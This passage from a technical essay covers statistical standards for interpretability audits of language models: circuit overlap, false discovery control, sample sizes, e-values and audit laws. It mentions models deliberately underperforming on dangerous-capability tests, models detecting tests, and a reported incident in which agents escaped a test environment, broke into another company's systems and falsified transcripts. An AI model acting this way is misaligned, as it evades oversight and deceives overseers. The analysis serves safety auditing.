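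The study's 75 circuits come from running ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The gap in the Jaccard index was 0.013 to 0.032, and its confidence interval excluded zero in every model. Someone who compared only edges might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

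To test this, the study took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges are specialized for rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition the edges came from. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

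The study also copied the internal state at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The copying worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence that they compute it the same way.

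The study applies BH at 0.05 to tests that compare circuits, conditions and models, so these tests don't give an error rate for individual edges. They also don't directly establish that there is one mechanism. In all five models, the study rejected the null hypothesis that the added edges help equally everywhere ($p \le 0.028$). The case for a single mechanism is instead based on the small size of the advantage, 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

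The study attributes even this small advantage to its replacement values, which came from corrupted prompts. With zeros instead, the advantage was at most 1.2 points, but the three largest models had almost no accuracy left to compare. With averages, the advantage was no longer significant in any model, but in the three largest it was about 5 to 7 points, larger than with the corrupted-prompt values. The loss of significance may therefore reflect noisier results, and is weak evidence that the advantage isn't real. It would be better to test whether the advantage is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

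The study does show that its method can detect two mechanisms when they are clearly separate. It trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the prompt's first token: copy a word from the prompt, or recall an answer memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas circuits from repeated runs on the same rule were interchangeable. These results don't show that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts.

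A second experiment, on verb agreement, gave similar results. Among three bands with words of matching length, circuits were 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others. After correction, this advantage was significant in only one of the five models (p = 0.023). The uncorrected p-value for that model was 1/216, the smallest the permutation test could give.

The circuits could vary because ACDC is noisy, because several minimal circuits fit equally well, or because the model contains several independent routes to the answer. The study's results directly support the first two explanations. They are also consistent with the third, the "A or B" case, but confirming it would require ablating several circuits together.

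### What a researcher can still claim

Researchers can handle redundancy by making claims about groups of components. Ablating A and B together destroys the behavior, so a researcher can report that the pair matters and control the FDR over pairs. But the number of tests grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, adding one component at a time. In the "A or B" network, however, no single ablation has an effect, so the search has no basis for choosing the first component.

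As with groups of knockoffs, a claim about a group doesn't show which members matter. The researcher can require that no smaller part of the group has the same effect, which takes more tests, but still can't attribute the effect to A or B individually.

A component is itself a group of edges, and claims about components can look much stronger than claims about edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* first kept only the edges that all five conditions shared, then kept every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. The shared components were therefore much closer to sufficient than the shared edges, partly because the second test restored many connections that ACDC had removed.

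*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of choosing one arbitrarily. For the "A or B" network, the report would list {A}, {B} and {A, B}. With a finite sample of prompts, a researcher could test each candidate circuit against the null hypothesis that its error is below a chosen margin, and keep every circuit that the test doesn't reject. At the 0.05 level, any particular circuit whose error is below the margin has at least a 95% chance of being kept. With few prompts, the researcher will also keep many circuits whose error is above the margin.

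This approach doesn't provide the single account of the mechanism that most readers want, and it is rarely feasible in full. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small, for example, form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets. Researchers can instead collect circuits from repeated searches, but a search with a systematic preference, like ACDC in the "A or B" network, will always miss some. Summarizing a long list also loses information. A researcher could report which components appear in every adequate circuit and which appear in at least one. For "A or B", the first list is empty and the second contains both components, which doesn't show that either one is enough by itself.

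Limiting each claim to a named intervention is the option that fits best with FDR control. Once the researcher has fixed the prompts, the score and the replacement value, the average effect of patching a component has a single value, however many circuits fit the behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this effect is identifiable. But the effect can't establish that the mechanism is located in that component.

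The intervention can also be a random combination of ablations, as in the design that switches off each head independently with 5% probability. In the "A or B" network with an input of 1, the output fails only when both components are off, which happens in one run in 400. Switching off either component therefore changes the distribution of the output, so a test with enough runs would detect both effects. With three identical copies, all three would be off in only one run in 8,000.

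You can't infer the result of one intervention from a claim about another. Suppose a developer who wants to shrink the "A or B" network learns that ablating A alone has no effect and that ablating B alone has no effect. Both statements are true, but if the developer relies on them to delete both components, the behavior will be destroyed.

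## What an audit would need to guarantee

The developer who deletes both A and B relies on claims about which components do *not* matter. An outside auditor would have to separate these from claims about which components do matter, because showing that some components drive the behavior takes different evidence from showing that no others do. FDR control limits errors only in claims that components matter.

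Safety questions often depend on the second claim. Suppose 30 heads cause a model to deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities. An auditor reports ten of them and no other heads, so the list has an FDP of zero. If the developer disables those ten and announces that the problem is fixed, the developer may well be wrong, because the other 20 are still active.

### How many prompts an absence claim needs

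To claim that nothing else matters, the auditor needs high power against every effect above a margin. Suppose the auditor tests GPT-2 small's 144 heads with a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 and wants a 95% chance of detecting a head whose average effect is one tenth of its standard deviation. Let $z_a$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $a$. A two-sided test then needs about

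$$n = \left(\frac{z_{0.05/288} + z_{0.05}}{\mu_e/\sigma_e}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{3.58 + 1.64}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}700$$

independent prompts. If the standard deviation is 0.5, this is enough to detect an average effect of 0.05, or about 1.4% of the model's logit difference. An effect half as large would need four times as many prompts. The auditor has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot sample, and a head that is noisier than expected will have less power.

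The number of components matters much less than the size of the effect. With 32,768 SAE features instead of 144 heads, the auditor needs about 4,200 prompts. The more rarely a feature is active, the more prompts the auditor needs to detect its effect. A feature that is active on one prompt in 100, and shifts the score by the same amount each time, has an average effect of about one tenth of its standard deviation. If it is active on only one prompt in 10,000, the auditor needs roughly 420,000 prompts.

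Testing 144 heads on 2,700 prompts takes about 395,000 runs, which is a modest amount of compute for a small model. Independent prompts are harder to get. With ten prompts per template and the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the auditor would need about 1,000 templates, far more than the 15 that Wang and colleagues used.

The 95% also applies to each head separately. If ten heads have effects of exactly this size and the tests are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 40%. The auditor needs about 4,900 prompts for a 95% chance of missing none, regardless of how many such heads there are. Failing to detect an effect doesn't clear a head, so the auditor should test every unlisted head with the reversed margin test described earlier. The same 4,900 prompts give a 95% chance of clearing every head whose true effect is zero.

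None of this protects against redundant components such as A and B, because even a perfect test of single components would miss both. Testing all pairs of heads takes only about 3,900 prompts but 40 million runs of the model, and testing all groups of three takes 2.4 billion runs.

Two checks that take less computation catch the simplest omissions. The auditor ablates all the listed components together and checks that the behavior disappears, then ablates everything else and checks that it remains. If either A or B is enough to produce the behavior, a list with only A fails the first check because B still produces it. If the behavior needs both A and B, the same list fails the second check. But a list can pass both checks and still omit two components that cancel each other, or a component that matters only when some of the listed ones are missing.

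### A bound on the list in hand

An FDR of 5% is an average over repetitions of a study, but an audit produces one list. In the earlier example with invented p-values, BH at 0.05 reported heads A to H and Holm's method reported A to E. With probability at least 95%, Holm's list contains no false discoveries. In that case, only F, G and H on BH's list can be false. The auditor can state with 95% confidence that at most three of the eight are false, which limits the FDP to 38%. After dropping G and H, the auditor can state with the same confidence that at most one of the remaining six is false.

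Li, Maathuis and Goeman (2024), in *Simultaneous false discovery proportion bounds via knockoffs and closed testing*, study guarantees of this form. A *simultaneous FDP bound* gives an upper limit $\overline{\mathrm{FDP}}(R)$ for every possible list $R$, such that

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{FDP}(R) \le \overline{\mathrm{FDP}}(R) \text{ for every } R\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Because the limits hold for all lists at once, the auditor can choose a list after seeing the results. FDR control doesn't allow this. Li and colleagues point out that a user can't remove a discovery, even one that conflicts with their expertise. If a procedure returns 20 heads, two of them false, and the auditor drops ten real ones as uninteresting, the FDP doubles from 10% to 20%.

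*Closed testing* is a general way to obtain such bounds. The auditor tests, for every set of components, the null hypothesis that no component in the set matters. The procedure rejects a set only if the test rejects that set and every larger set containing it. The number of false discoveries on a list is then at most the size of the list's largest subset that the procedure does not reject.

To see why, consider the set of all components that don't matter. The test of this set wrongly rejects it with probability at most 5%. If the set is not rejected, the procedure cannot reject any of its subsets, including the set of false discoveries on whichever list the auditor picks, so there can't be more false discoveries on that list than the bound allows.

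With 144 heads, there are too many sets to test one by one, so the auditor needs a shortcut that gives the same answer. The result also depends on the test used for each set. Bonferroni's method again gives a limit of three out of eight for BH's list. More powerful tests can give lower limits, but some need assumptions about dependence.

For knockoffs, the limits follow from the fair-coin signs of the null statistics. According to an older formula that Li and colleagues improve on, the number of false discoveries above a cut-off $t$ is, with confidence $1-\alpha$, at most

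$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\log(2-\alpha)}\,\big(1 + N^-(t)\big),$$

where the fraction is about 4.49 for 95% confidence. Enkhbayar's list of 129 sentiment features had 11 statistics on the negative side, so the limit is $4.49 \times 12$, or 53 features after rounding down. Even with perfect knockoffs, this formula would allow up to 41% of that list to be false, compared with the 10% that Enkhbayar suggested researchers could report. A sharper bound might give a lower figure, but it would need the individual statistics.

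*False Discovery Proportion control for aggregated Knockoffs* (Blain, Thirion and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to results combined from many knockoff draws. Combining draws also makes the list depend less on chance. The paper sets the limits by simulating coin tosses, which requires no further data. All these bounds still assume valid p-values or knockoffs.

### Looking at results before the end

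An auditor may want to check results as they come in and stop early if they are clear, but ordinary p-values don't control the error rate when used this way. If the auditor tests a head that has no effect after each of five equal batches of prompts, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false discovery is about 14%. With ten looks it is 19%, and with no limit on the number of looks it approaches 100%.

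The betting tests described earlier solve this problem. An *e-value* is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. To test whether ablating head $e$ lowers the score by more than a margin $\delta$ on average, let $D_{e,i}$ be the drop in the score on prompt $i$. Starting from one unit, the auditor's imaginary money after $n$ prompts is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i (D_{e,i} - \delta)\big).$$

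The auditor chooses the stake $\lambda_i \ge 0$ before seeing prompt $i$. If the true average drop is at most $\delta$, no stake gives an expected profit, and the probability that the money *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt. No factor may be negative, so a single prompt's effect must have a known limit. The probability of the right name meets this requirement because it lies between 0 and 1, but the logit difference has no such limit.

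To turn many e-values into a list, the auditor can use the *e-BH procedure*, as Khera did. For a list of $k$ components, each must have an e-value of at least $m/(kq)$. With 144 heads and $q = 0.1$, a list of one head requires an e-value of at least 1,440, while a list of ten requires at least 144 for each head. If each prompt is a fresh draw, each e-value remains valid even if the auditor decides when to stop based on the results for all 144 heads.

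This freedom means that some audits need more prompts than a test with a fixed sample size. For the head in the sample size calculation, with a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads and both directions, the money must reach 5,760. With the ideal stake, this takes about 1,700 prompts on average and at most about 3,300 in 95% of audits, while the fixed-size test takes 2,700. But the ideal stake depends on the size of the effect, so an auditor who has to guess that size will usually need more prompts. A small e-value doesn't show that a head is unimportant. To show that, the auditor must also bet against the hypothesis that the effect is at least as large as the margin.

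E-values are also easy to combine. As Blain and colleagues note, the average of two e-values is another e-value. Two auditors who test the same head can therefore average their e-values, even if they used the same prompts.

### A fixed plan and the auditor's own prompts

Every calculation above assumes that the auditor chose the score, the replacement value, the margin and the components before seeing the data. An auditor can prove this by registering the plan publicly, or by depositing it with a third party if the developer could exploit a public plan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology and the social sciences adopted preregistration after their replication crisis. It also cites a neuroscience study in which research groups reached different results from the same dataset and question.

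The paper proposes that researchers declare which questions about the model an explanation should answer and how often each arises, what kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure a wrong answer. For an audit of heads, these would be the ablations and prompts, the possible lists of heads, and the score. The plan should also state when the auditor will stop and how the auditor will handle prompts the model gets wrong. Registering the plan doesn't guarantee that the score is a good one. With simultaneous bounds, the auditor can choose which list to report after seeing the results.

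The prompts should be a random sample from a population that the auditor has declared, and the developer should not see them beforehand. Prompts generated by the auditor's own program fully meet both requirements. Logs from real use are more relevant, but the developer controls them and may have to withhold private conversations. With either source, the audit can miss rare inputs. A trigger phrase that occurs in one prompt in 100,000 has a 97% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,700 prompts.

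A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's own models, lists as a limitation that these models may detect tests more often than the company believes. If a model can distinguish test prompts from real use, even a large sample of those prompts does not represent real use.

### Trying the audit on models with known circuits

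An auditor can test the whole procedure on models with planted circuits and count how often it reports the wrong components or misses the right ones. These tests can reveal faulty code, invalid p-values and dependence that the theory does not account for. Known circuits can come from the compiled programs that Shi and colleagues used, or from small transformers trained to follow separate rules.

The number of planted circuits limits what the auditor can conclude. Khera's method made no false discoveries in ten synthetic runs. If each run had a 26% chance of a false discovery, all ten would still be clean about 5% of the time, so the result rules out only higher rates. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 59 runs, all clean. Estimating power takes a similar number of runs, with planted effects just above the margin, because large effects are easy to find.

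Planted circuits are also simpler than those learned in ordinary training, so a procedure that works on compiled programs could fail on a model with backup heads and features that share directions. The auditor can test part of the procedure on the audited model by measuring each head's effect on a million prompts, treating the averages as the true effects, and repeating the audit on many random samples of 2,700 prompts. This checks the error rate and power for the chosen null hypotheses, but not whether those hypotheses express what readers care about.

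### The developer's tools and later versions of the model

A developer who supplies the SAE determines which features the auditor can test. The error rate is still valid if the developer fixes the SAE before the auditor draws the prompts, regardless of why the developer chose it. However, an absence claim covers only the features in that SAE. An SAE reproduces a layer's activations imperfectly, and the mechanism could lie in the part it omits. The auditor can ablate this remainder as an additional component, or train a second SAE independently. Testing heads and MLPs instead of features avoids the problem but supports less specific claims.

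A developer who supplies the software could also introduce an error like the one Huang found in a common way of ablating heads. Running the developer's code on more prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. The auditor should write the ablation code independently, or at least test the developer's code on a model where the right answer is known.

The guarantee also covers only one set of weights. The auditor can record a cryptographic hash of the weight file, a short code that changes if any weight does, so that others can tell which version the audit covered. After further training, the auditor can renew the claim that the listed components matter by retesting only those components, but must test every component again to renew the claim that no others matter. If the developer used the audit's results to train the model, the behavior may now depend on components that the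 first audit correctly ruled out. Even with the same weights, a new system prompt or a new group of users changes the population of inputs.

### What the law asks of auditors

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from 2028. It applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations.

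The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on its "frontier AI framework", the published procedures it uses to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The audit report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methodology. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, and may not make payment depend on the result.

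The audit provisions don't mention evidence from a model's activations, and they set no error rate for technical claims. A developer could promise interpretability tests in its framework. The auditor would have to check that the developer ran them, which is different from checking that the results are right. The act calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is no such standard for claims about components. The act also requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, but the audit remains annual.

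*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft of those rules allowed the Commission to demand, among other things, internal access, the model's weights, and access to inspect and modify the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

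An auditor with that access could run every ablation described here, so the EU's rules come closer to internal evidence than the Illinois act does. But access to weights only lets an auditor collect evidence. Article 92 doesn't specify how many prompts an expert should use or how often a finding may be wrong.

### Reviews of frontier models in late 2026

Anthropic's report makes the hardest kind of absence claim, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. Misalignment here means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. The company supports the claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

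In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which in the terms used here is a doubt about the power of its tests.

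Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It was not an audit of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A later project had much more access but left readers with less to check. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the same project, reports that Anthropic redacted most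 of the evidence METR found most informative. An audit of components could publish its plan, error rate and number of prompts, which would reveal less about a model than the evidence itself and would let readers at least check the arithmetic.

Investigators have also worked without internal evidence after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and relied on about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry's blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91 pages. METR could not query the main model involved, so it could not run ablations. It also found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the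 transcripts it evaluated, which makes evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' own writing more valuable.

Developers increasingly want such evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely toward safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team uses tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic runs monitors based on these tools in production. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

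A monitor also needs a different guarantee than a circuit does. It can be useful without identifying the components responsible, as long as someone has measured how often it raises false alarms and misses bad behavior. Measuring misses requires examples of the behavior. Developers can stage these, but staged examples, like planted circuits, may be easier to detect than real ones.

### A model audit statement

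An audit statement about components should name seven things. The table gives an example for GPT-2 small and compares it with what an auditor could state about a current frontier model.

| Entry | Example for GPT-2 small | For a frontier model today |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Logit difference between the right and wrong names | Possible for narrow tasks, but "misalignment" has no agreed score |
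| Population | Prompts from 15 fixed templates with random names, places and objects | Possible for generated prompts; real use requires the developer's logs |
| Intervention | Patching from a matched prompt with a third name | Possible with access to the weights |
| Margin | An average effect of 0.1 | Possible, but nobody has an agreed way to justify the number |
| Family of components | All 144 attention heads | Possible for heads and MLPs; for features, only those in a given SAE |
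| Error rate | 5% chance of any false discovery | Possible with independent prompts and a fixed plan |
| Power | 95% chance of listing every head with an effect of at least 0.15 | Possible for single components, but not for most combinations |

With about 4,900 prompts, the auditor of GPT-2 small could sign the following statement:

> On prompts from these 15 templates, patching any listed head changes the logit difference by more than 0.1 on average. The procedure had at most a 5% chance of listing a head for which this is false. If no head's effect has a standard deviation above 0.5, it also had at most a 5% chance of omitting a head whose average effect is 0.15 or more.

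Some gap, here from 0.1 to 0.15, is unavoidable because no finite sample can reliably separate heads just above the margin from heads just below it. The statement holds whether or not a head in the gap is on the list. The auditor can narrow the gap to 0.025 with four times as many prompts.

For a frontier model, an auditor with access to the weights could fill in every entry for a narrow, scorable behavior and a declared set of prompts, but would have to choose the margin by judgment. The developer would need to permit several hundred thousand runs or more, because the number of runs grows with the number of components. The auditor could not yet write an equivalent statement for Anthropic's claim about unknown misalignment, because that claim has no defined score for the behavior and no defined population of inputs to sample from. Even for the narrow behavior, the entry for power would have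 to be "95% for single components, unknown for most combinations".
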